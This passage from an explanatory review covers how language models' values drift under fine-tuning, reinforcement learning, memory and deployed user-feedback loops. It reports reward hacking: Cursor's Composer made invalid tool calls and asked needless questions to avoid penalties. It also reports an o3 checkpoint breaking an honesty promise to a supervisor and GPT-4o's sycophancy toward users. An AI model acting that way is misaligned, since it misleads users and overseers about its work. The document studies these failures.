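As in KTO, ρ is the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the current model and its probability under the reference policy. The average of ρ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for departing from the reference policy. Bhatia and colleagues used 0.05, so an answer ten times as likely as under the reference policy has its reward reduced by 0.05 × ln 10, or about 0.12. When they lowered β, PPO moved the model's stances further.

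Adding the KL penalty, or changing the reference policy it uses, is a kind of reward change because it alters the best policy. The penalty subtracts more from the reward for answers that have become more common than they were under the reference policy. The reference policy therefore does not act as a reward baseline, which would subtract the same amount from every answer to a prompt and leave the best policy unchanged.

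Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, measured how well such a penalty protects a model's alignment while it learns something unrelated to its values. They further trained four small models that had already gone through alignment training, using mathematics or programming tasks. Before and after this training, they tested 15 aspects of alignment, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, agreement with users' mistaken views, and willingness to be shut down.

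Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions shifted these measures by an average of 4.96 percentage points and at most 26. Of 60 combinations of model and measure, 18 shifted by more than 5 points. Improvements were about as common as deteriorations. Reinforcement learning with GRPO, which used rewards for answers that a program could check, shifted the measures by only 1.53 points on average. Only three combinations shifted by more than 5 points, all in the largest model. Two of these shifts were improvements, but the model also became much more likely to invent facts.

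GRPO's baseline, which acts as the reference level, rises as a model solves more problems. It therefore moved throughout the reinforcement learning runs, but the models' alignment hardly changed. This suggests that a moving baseline need not cause value drift, although Elcock and colleagues did not test a fixed baseline. Alignment may have changed so little for other reasons, since the runs also included a KL penalty, and GRPO trains a model on its own answers, whereas fine-tuning trains it to imitate someone else's.

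To isolate the penalty's effect, they added it to supervised fine-tuning in two of the models, using the same data and varying only β.

| Penalty strength β | Average shift (points) | Measures beyond the 5-point margin, of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 |

The strongest penalty halved the drift, while the weakest barely reduced it. The penalty also reversed some improvements, because it pulls the model back towards its old behaviour even when the new behaviour is better.

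Stopping training early is unlikely to be a good substitute, because much of the drift had already happened by the time the models had learned the task. Some measures, such as agreement with users' mistaken views, got worse and then partly recovered, but the models' internal representations kept moving away from where they started. A model that regains its old score may therefore still differ internally from the original.

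### Replacing the reference policy

A KL penalty limits how far a model moves from a reference policy. If a developer trains each release from the previous one and also uses the previous one as the reference, the penalty limits only the change from one release to the next.

With enough training, the best policy under the penalty is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

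which is the relation that DPO is built on. Take the assistant that has to choose between a frank reply to a flawed business plan and a flattering one. It starts out flattering the user 10 percent of the time. Suppose the flattering reply earns 0.2 more reward on average and β is also 0.2. One round of training then multiplies the odds of flattery by e, or about 2.72. The table follows the assistant through four rounds with an unchanged reward rule. The distances are KL divergences, and they refer to the assistant whose reference policy the developer replaces. (These figures are a calculation, not experimental results.)

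| Round | Flattery, fixed reference | Flattery, replaced reference | Distance from previous release | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 23% | 45% | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 23% | 69% | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 23% | 86% | 0.08 | 1.58 |

If the reference is fixed, further rounds change nothing, because the assistant has already reached the point where more flattery would increase the penalty by more than the reward. If the reference is replaced after each round, the odds of flattery grow by the same factor each time. Training for n rounds then gives the same result as a single round with a penalty of β/n, so the protection gradually disappears. By the third round, the assistant flatters about seven times out of ten. An operator who compared each release only with the one before would never see a distance above 0.12.

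PPO has a moving reference of this kind in addition to its KL penalty. In the version Chen and colleagues describe, the objective compares the model with the policy from just before the current update, and gives no extra credit for making a good answer more than, say, 1.2 times as likely as it was under that policy. This limits how fast the model changes, but it doesn't limit the total change, because small steps can add up, as with the moving copy in Humanline.

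There can be good reasons to replace the reference policy. Chen and colleagues say continual alignment has to deal with changing preferences, and a permanent penalty would hold a model to preferences its users no longer have. The models in Liu and colleagues' Humanline experiments also followed instructions better when the reference policy was replaced every few steps.

### One task after another

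Elcock and colleagues trained each of their models on one task. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on four tasks in a row: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Their method changes which examples the models learn from and uses no reward or baseline.

Their measure of drift uses the *VISAGE* score, which describes how well a model's refusals survive small disturbances to its weights. Let S(α) be the percentage of harmful requests that succeed after someone adds random noise of size α to the weights. The score averages the remaining safety margin over many random disturbances, and drift is the loss of score since the start:

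$$\text{VISAGE}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\alpha\,[\,100 - S(\alpha)\,], \qquad \text{drift}_t = \text{VISAGE}(\theta_0) - \text{VISAGE}(\theta_t)$$

The average excludes disturbances so large that every harmful request succeeds. A model's score can fall before its ordinary behaviour changes much, because the score also reflects how close its refusals are to collapsing. Bach and colleagues therefore also counted how often harmful requests succeeded without noise.

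The researchers suspected that a few examples cause most of the damage. For each example, they calculated the *gradient*, which determines the direction and size of the change that training on it makes to the weights. They then fine-tuned a Qwen model on different selections of 3,000 examples from a set of 15,000 harmless ones. The model's VISAGE score was 78.5 before fine-tuning. The drift was 29.7 after training on the examples with the largest gradients, 21.5 after training on a random selection, and 13.0 after training on examples with medium-sized gradients.

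The examples with the largest gradients were typically harmless questions with very short correct answers. An aligned model would have answered them at length, so fitting them required a large change to the model. After training on them, the model's output was closer to that of the original pretrained model, which had not yet learned to refuse requests. The drift may therefore be a form of forgetting, in which the model loses a learned restraint rather than acquiring a new aim.

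The next table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the four tasks.

| Training method | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| Random selection of examples | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| KL penalty towards the original model | 33.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 |
| Medium-gradient examples only | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

Filtering the examples cut the success rate by more than half in all three models. The results from random selection show that training on fewer examples explains only part of this drop. Task performance stayed about the same or improved, but filtering required 51 percent more computation. Selecting the examples with the smallest gradients made the models even safer but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. The success rates varied a lot between stages, so the averages are imprecise.

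The KL penalty hardly helped here, even though Bach and colleagues used the original aligned model as the reference. This result may be consistent with that of Elcock and colleagues, who also found little benefit from a weak penalty. A penalty may also miss value drift if it compares the model with its reference only on the training prompts. A model can stay close to its reference on medical questions and still change how it responds to a request for help with a crime.

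### Changing the reward

Researchers have also tested whether changing what a model is rewarded for changes its general behaviour. In 2026, OpenAI researchers rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and found improvements on a range of alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with open models and their own training scenarios. In GPT-OSS-20B, the rewarded traits improved in subjects not covered in training, and the model resisted prompts that tried to give it a harmful persona. The effects were much weaker in two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data were not good enough for newer models, which also had less room to improve.

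In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, set its own reward. After each answer, the program prompted the model for a number from 0 to 9 and used it as the reward in GRPO. All 60 runs started from the same weights and used the same prompts in the same order, but they produced very different models. Some claimed human-like feelings, one wrote like a party loyalist, and one learned to state that its answer deserved full marks.

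GRPO subtracts the average reward of each group of answers, so the model learned only from differences between its ratings, and rating everything a 9 would have taught it nothing. Training on those differences changed the weights that produced the next ratings, so the reward rule and the model's behaviour changed together. Zhong calls this a toy project. Many of the trained models also answered yes to almost any question, which makes their claims to be conscious hard to interpret. The variety of outcomes still suggests that small chance differences can grow large when nothing outside the model fixes the reward.

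### Siding with the grader

Training can also change what a model pursues while the reward rule stays the same. A model rewarded for working code might learn to write working code, or it might learn to work out what its *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers, rewards. The two outcomes look the same as long as the grader rewards only working code.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, which stated that the grader prefers one style of code and that users prefer another. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies the same programming tasks. If a style f becomes more common when the grader is supposed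 to prefer it, the model is siding with the grader. The measure is

$$\Delta_f = \text{logit}\,R(\text{grader prefers } f) - \text{logit}\,R(\text{users prefer } f)$$

where R is the share of answers in style f, and logit R is the logarithm of R/(1 − R).

The documents always gave the grader and another party conflicting preferences because simpler versions had failed. A model that learned only the grader's preferences tended to infer that users shared them, so following the grader could have been an attempt to please users. Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

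They then applied it to checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader, on average across 14 sets of programming tasks. In one test, a model could complete its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor to be honest. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents state that the grader rewards task completion | Documents state that the grader rewards honesty | Gap (points) |
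|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The gap grew from about 0.75 to about 4.2 in log-odds. Højmark and colleagues varied what the models had learned about the reward and compared different amounts of training. They did not experimentally change the reward rule or the baseline between the two checkpoints.

Of the results in these studies, this one is the closest to value drift as defined here, because both checkpoints learned from the same documents and faced the same choice. The gap changed comparatively little during training when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and European law, which makes it less likely that the later checkpoint had simply absorbed the documents better.

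A model can side with the grader without cheating. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could fake its test results but decides against it because the grader would probably notice. It behaves as its developers intended, but for the wrong reason. Siding with the grader and cheating are related, however. Højmark and colleagues found an average shift of 86 points in the grader's favour in an open model that had learned to cheat on tests, compared with 33 in the unmodified model.

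*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a student project on a single family of models, but it is a good reason not to assume that training always produces the effect seen in o3.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a mathematical framework for explaining such differences. *Trait Selection Decomposition* measures which training pressures make a trait more or less common. A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that variety in the training tasks is one such pressure. In this model, with enough variety, reward-seeking dominates by the end of training even if it was very unlikely at the start.

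Suppose a model divides its practice equally among 10 kinds of task, each with its own trick that earns full reward. Each trick then gets a tenth of the practice. With 1,000 kinds of task and the same total practice, each trick gets a thousandth, but the habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn reward on all of them. If this reasoning is right, the variety of the training data can cause value drift even when every reward rule and baseline stays the same.

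### Fixed weights and growing memory

A model's behaviour can also drift while its weights stay fixed, if its context or memory keeps growing. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) gave language models opposing positions on a policy issue and measured their stances with a fixed questionnaire over repeated rounds. In the five models they tested without discussion, every agent kept its assigned side for 20 rounds. When agents discussed the issue with each other, groups of GPT-4.1 agents kept their opposing positions, groups of Claude Sonnet 5 agents kept them only partly, and groups of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 agents gave them up.

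The text in the agents' context varied, and the passage of time alone evidently did not change their views. The experiment had no reward or baseline. It is also unclear whether the change counts as value drift, because the definition holds information fixed and the discussion gave the agents new arguments. An agent that changes its mind after hearing a good argument may be working as its designers intended, although it is a poor stand-in for a committed partisan in a social simulation.

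Memory carries such influences from one conversation to the next. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested how stored memories affect an agent's use of software tools. Each agent faced the same scenarios with no memories, with neutral memories and with biased ones. The paper measured drift as the rate of worse tool use with biased memories minus the rate with neutral ones, which excludes any harm from having memories at all. Biased memories caused drift in every model tested, and could have nearly the full effect even when they were a small share of the stored memories. The experiment changed the memories but not the model's weights, so deleting the biased memories should remove the drift.

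An agent's notes can become biased even if no one plants false ones. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising can turn a mild preference into a strong one. A note that a user "prefers trains when convenient" might become "prefers trains" in the first summary and "do not book flights" in the third. The paper proposes measuring this drift by comparing numerical representations of the current memory and a protected original record. This would probably catch large changes, but adding a single "not" may reverse what the agent does while barely changing the representation. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how fast such drift happens.

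Some figures for the speed of drift come from simulations. In *Agent Drift* (2026), drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and one type had affected nearly half of the agents by 600. These results come from 847 simulated workflows, not from observations of working systems. Measurements to check them against may be scarce. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for threats that build up across sessions. (Production incidents are better evidence of how quickly deployed systems change.)

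The simulated figures depend on what the simulation assumes about how errors build up. The experiments on discussion and memory also suggest that the number of interactions is the wrong way to measure how soon an agent will drift. That probably depends much more on what enters its memory than on how long it has been running. Agents on their own held their positions for 20 rounds, while a few biased notes were enough to change how other agents used their tools.

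## Deployed systems updated from user feedback

Users of a deployed product choose the questions and decide how to score the answers, whereas researchers do both in laboratory studies of drift. Some companies now turn users' reactions into training data within hours. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues that more companies should, because an agent that doesn't learn from the reward available after release performs worse than it could. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has described two systems that train on users' reactions in this way.

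### Cursor Tab and the reward for silence

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025 it was handling more than 400 million requests a day. Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the model has to learn when to show nothing as well as what to suggest. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If the programmer accepts with probability p, a suggestion earns on average

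$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A model that maximises this reward makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent.

Suppose Cursor added 0.25 to both suggestion outcomes, so that acceptance earned 1 and rejection 0, and left silence at 0. A suggestion would then earn p on average. Even one with a 1 percent chance of acceptance would beat silence, and the threshold would disappear. If Cursor added 0.25 to all three outcomes, the threshold would stay at 25 percent. In general it is

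$$p^* = \frac{r_{\text{silence}} - r_{\text{rejected}}}{r_{\text{accepted}} - r_{\text{rejected}}}$$

The reward for silence is therefore the reference level that a suggestion has to beat. In Cursor's example this level is fixed. If it were based on the assistant's own recent success, the assistant would make fewer and fewer suggestions until it stopped making any.

Policy-gradient methods work best on data from the current policy, so Cursor sends each new checkpoint to users, collects their reactions and trains on them. Rolling out a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The model learns in steps, but for most purposes this is continual learning.

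The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and almost all of the gain came from interrupting them less often. For example, if they had previously accepted 30 out of 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 out of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49.

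A higher acceptance rate alone would be weak evidence of improvement. In *Windsurf Tab v2* (2026), Cognition, whose editor Windsurf competes with Cursor, points out that a developer can raise the rate by showing fewer suggestions. Cognition kept the frequency of predictions constant and looked at how much code users accepted. Some users called a model too aggressive while others called the same model not bold enough, so Cognition let users choose how aggressive the suggestions should be.

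### Composer and the options that escaped a penalty

Cursor applied a similar method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026) report that they can ship a new version as often as every five hours. Each cycle turns billions of tokens (word fragments) from real use into rewards, adjusts the weights and runs tests before release. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time, the share of Composer 1.5's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 percent. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent and response times by 10.3 percent. Faster responses may explain some of the drop in complaints.

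Two loopholes in the reward caused problems, one of them involving tool calls. Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. A discarded example could never bring a negative reward, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Discarding an example has the same effect on training as giving it a reward equal to the baseline. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns 0 and the algorithm subtracts an average reward of 0.6 from every example it keeps. On a task with a 20 percent chance of success, genuine attempts get an average signal of −0.4, so they become less common. Broken calls are discarded and get no signal, but they become more common because the probabilities have to sum to 1.

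If the agent gets better at other tasks and the average rises to 0.8, attempts at a task with a 70 percent chance of success go from an average signal of +0.1 to −0.1, so training starts to favour broken calls there too. These numbers are only an illustration, because Cursor has not published its baseline. Williams's proof that a baseline makes no difference on average assumes that the algorithm subtracts it whatever the agent does. Discarding some examples breaks that assumption, so a shift in the baseline can change what the agent learns to do even though the reward rule is the same. Cursor closed the loophole by keeping the broken calls and treating them as failures.

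The other loophole involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of making an edit. It began doing this when an edit was risky. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not penalise asking too many.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for an edit that the user keeps, −1 for an edit that the user removes, and 0 for asking a question. Making an edit then has a higher expected reward than asking a question only if the user is more than 50 percent likely to keep the edit. If programmers would like to see edits that they are 40 percent likely to keep, a penalty of 0.4 on each question would lower the threshold to 30 percent. Cursor changed its reward function but has not published the change.

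Cursor caught the problem because it tracked the share of responses containing edits, which was falling steeply. The problem would not have shown up in the reward, because avoiding risky edits increased it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when the users are real than when they are simulated, and that each exploit amounts to a bug report. That is true only if the company learns of users' annoyance. When Cursor discarded the broken tool calls, it also discarded the reactions of the users who received them.

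The shift from edits to questions is probably the closest thing to value drift in these company reports. Composer's behaviour changed a lot before anyone revised the rule. But the edit rate came from live traffic, so a run of vaguer requests would also lower it.

### Releases with a new mix of rewards

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is the best-known case of user feedback going wrong, but it did not involve continual learning. OpenAI trained a new version, tested it and released it to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April. The new model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation) late on 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

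OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to a combination of changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changing the weights on reward components can reverse a choice even if the components themselves stay the same. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.6 on the primary signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.4 and 0.9. With all the weight on the primary signal, the frank reply leads by 0.2. With 30 percent of the weight on users' ratings, its lead falls to 0.02, and with 40 percent, the flattering reply leads by 0.04. The reversal comes from a change in the reward rather than a shift in the baseline. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

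Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users. The A/B test was a poor check on a model trained partly on users' approval, because it also mostly measured approval.

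It is uncertain how much the thumbs signal contributed, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and has not published a comparison of versions trained with and without each change.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta did make such a comparison, with a different signal, in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a message with a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on this prediction, with the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

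| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. Models trained on this feedback became more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions, and tended to end conversations. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly while the user was still typing.

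Hearts are rare, so a 28 percent increase means a rise from 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. Messages containing "bye" rose from 720 to 2,800 per 100,000. This is the strongest evidence from a deployed product that changing the reward mix changes behaviour, because the versions differed only in that mix. All three versions used a fixed reward model, so the experiment does not show what happens when users' own standards change.

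Meta has also trained a series of models on successive rounds of feedback. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The last eight followed the public launch in July 2024, and seven of those increased engagement in seven-day A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in how widely people used the characters and 19.4 percent in how much they used them.

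Version 12 was the exception. The reward model scored version 12's answers higher than its predecessor's on 70.7 percent of prompts from user traffic but only 43.7 percent of prompts from internal testers, and use per person fell by 2.9 percent. Nie and colleagues concluded that version 12 had overfitted to the reward model, and they now treat a win rate above 65 percent as a warning. They also found users' own signals so noisy that they relied mainly on comparisons by trained annotators.

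Two reference levels move in this process. The KL penalty compares the model with an average of earlier checkpoints, which follows the model as training continues. Each A/B test compares a new version with the one it would replace. A favourable result shows that people used the new version more during the week of the test, but not that they would still prefer it to the first version months later.

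### Users who get used to a product

People often try something because it is new. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), a paper on online experiments, calls this a novelty effect when the extra interest fades with time. In a primacy effect, the response grows as users get used to the change. In both cases, a short test can lead a company to the wrong decision.

Suppose each of eight releases raises use by 4 percent for a week only because it is new, and the gain disappears before the next release. All eight tests would show a gain, and compounding the gains would suggest total growth of 37 percent, even though use had returned to its starting level. Meta's gains may well be more durable, but Meta would have had to keep some users on an early version throughout to find out.

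*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a method Google developed to measure whether people learn to ignore advertisements on its search page. An ordinary A/B test mixes two effects of showing more advertisements. People may click more because there are more to click on, but they may also become less willing to click on each one.

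To isolate the second effect, Hohnhold and colleagues ran the two versions for as long as several months and then showed both groups the same page. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what the groups had learned. To track the learning as it happened, they also showed the new version each day to a fresh random sample of people who normally saw the old one, and compared them with people who had seen the new version all along. Both groups saw the same page that day, so only their past experience differed.

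People's willingness to click rose or fell towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, much as a running average approaches a new reward. According to the full paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the direction depended on how relevant earlier advertisements had been and how good the pages behind them were. Google used these results to cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search page by about half over two years, although a short test would probably have favoured more advertisements. It reported that the cut was good for the business as well as for users.

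Similar evidence exists for AI assistants. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it warmer and more personal for some people and more formal for others. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the formal ones. At the rates of change they report, a test limited to the first five sessions would have found a lead of about 10 points.

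Users rated the warm and formal versions as similarly helpful throughout the month. They became sadder about ending their conversations, especially with the warm versions, although most of that increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Their enjoyment faded without a matching loss of attachment. This resembles adaptation more than satiation, so a falling engagement score doesn't show that users want less of the product.

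Other trials do not find a general decline. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants in every condition rated a chatbot as more competent and useful with each session, perhaps because they were learning how to use it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks, and the only session rating that rose was how well people felt the AI understood them. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a similar measure fell. Whether ratings rise or fall evidently depends on which quality people rate, and probably on the assistant and the topic.

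### Falling ratings for unchanged models

Those trials lasted weeks, and their participants got to know a single assistant. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied a longer period, from May 2023 to August 2024, on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models without knowing which models they are. Voters can pick a winner, declare a tie or say that both answers are bad. The analysis covered 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions had not changed.

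Voters' standard for an acceptable answer went up while their ranking of the models stayed stable. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs that people had judged often in both years, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall. But when voters in 2024 picked a winner, they picked the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start.

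Voters whom Chen, Zheng and Zhu could follow for at least a month became harsher themselves, by 1.90 points a month, so a change in who was voting does not explain the result. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. Seeing a strong model did not make a voter's next verdict harsher, so the standard seems to move slowly, like a running average with a small step size.

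The most plausible rival explanation is that users asked harder questions over time. Controlling for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts barely changed the estimate, and the rise was still 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts. But the data did not include the text of the prompts, so the study could not compare votes on identical questions. It also cannot show that better AI caused the harsher verdicts. The models on the site improved so steadily that anything else that grew over those months would fit equally well, and voters may have become better at spotting mistakes.

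Ratings can fall while quality stays the same if users' standards rise. Suppose the quality of an assistant's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and users approve of anything above 20, which is 80 percent of the answers. If their threshold rises to 40, they approve of only 60 percent, although the answers are as good as before. If the assistant also improves every answer by 20 points, the approval rate stays at 80 percent despite the improvement. Something similar happened across Chatbot Arena. The average model of August 2024 would have been expected to score about 78 percent against the average model of May 2023, yet the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 19.4 to 20.6 percent.

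Ratings can also drift upwards. Chen, Zheng and Zhu cite research on an online labour market in which average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching rise in quality.

When users become stricter, they change the reward for a system that learns from their approval, without anyone at the company deciding to change it. A running-average baseline would offset much of this change if approval fell about equally for all answers, but a fixed reference level would not. Suppose programmers used to accept one kind of Tab suggestion 28 percent of the time and now accept it 23 percent of the time. Its average reward drops from +0.03 to −0.02, and the model learns to withhold it, although neither the suggestion nor Cursor's rule has changed. The programmers may want that, but the company could easily mistake the effect of stricter users for a decline in the model.

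The stable rankings on Chatbot Arena suggest that comparisons between two answers are safer than separate verdicts on each. Thumbs-up ratings, hearts and accepted suggestions are separate verdicts, so a developer who pools several years of them mixes different standards. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested a correction for this on 18 unchanged models. For each model, they used votes on pairs that did not include it to estimate the monthly shift in votes, then subtracted that shift. The correction reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

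### What the companies have not published

Neither of Cursor's posts gives the number of users, the length of the tests or the margins of error. The post on Tab does not explain how Cursor compared the new model with the old one, so part of the difference could come from a change in who was using the editor or what they were working on. Han and colleagues do report sample sizes, confidence intervals and reward weights.

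The full reward rules are mostly secret. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain that Tab's real reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and on the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code. The rules must also define what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Tab's training in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the programmer has not pressed Tab within 10 seconds. A programmer who reads carefully and accepts after 12 seconds would train that model to withhold suggestions. Composer's history suggests that such small details can matter a lot, and outsiders cannot check for them.

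Long-term results are missing too. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who left more of them were more likely to still be active in their second week. But they did not report whether the models trained to earn hearts kept more users. They warn that the models' tendency to say goodbye may harm engagement in the long run. Nie and colleagues tested each version for only a week. Cursor has published no measurements of whether programmers' standards changed as they got used to Tab or Composer.

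A company that updates its model every few hours could collect much of this evidence cheaply by freezing one checkpoint and serving it to a small random group of users. If the frozen model's acceptance rate falls, the users or their work must have changed. The difference between the frozen and live models' acceptance rates would show how much the updates had improved acceptance, and sending both models the same stored requests would show whether the updates had also changed what the model favours. If so, the company could return to the frozen checkpoint, much as OpenAI returned to an earlier version in April 2025. OpenAI's release and rollback took about five days, and Cursor could have shipped about 24 versions of Composer in that time.
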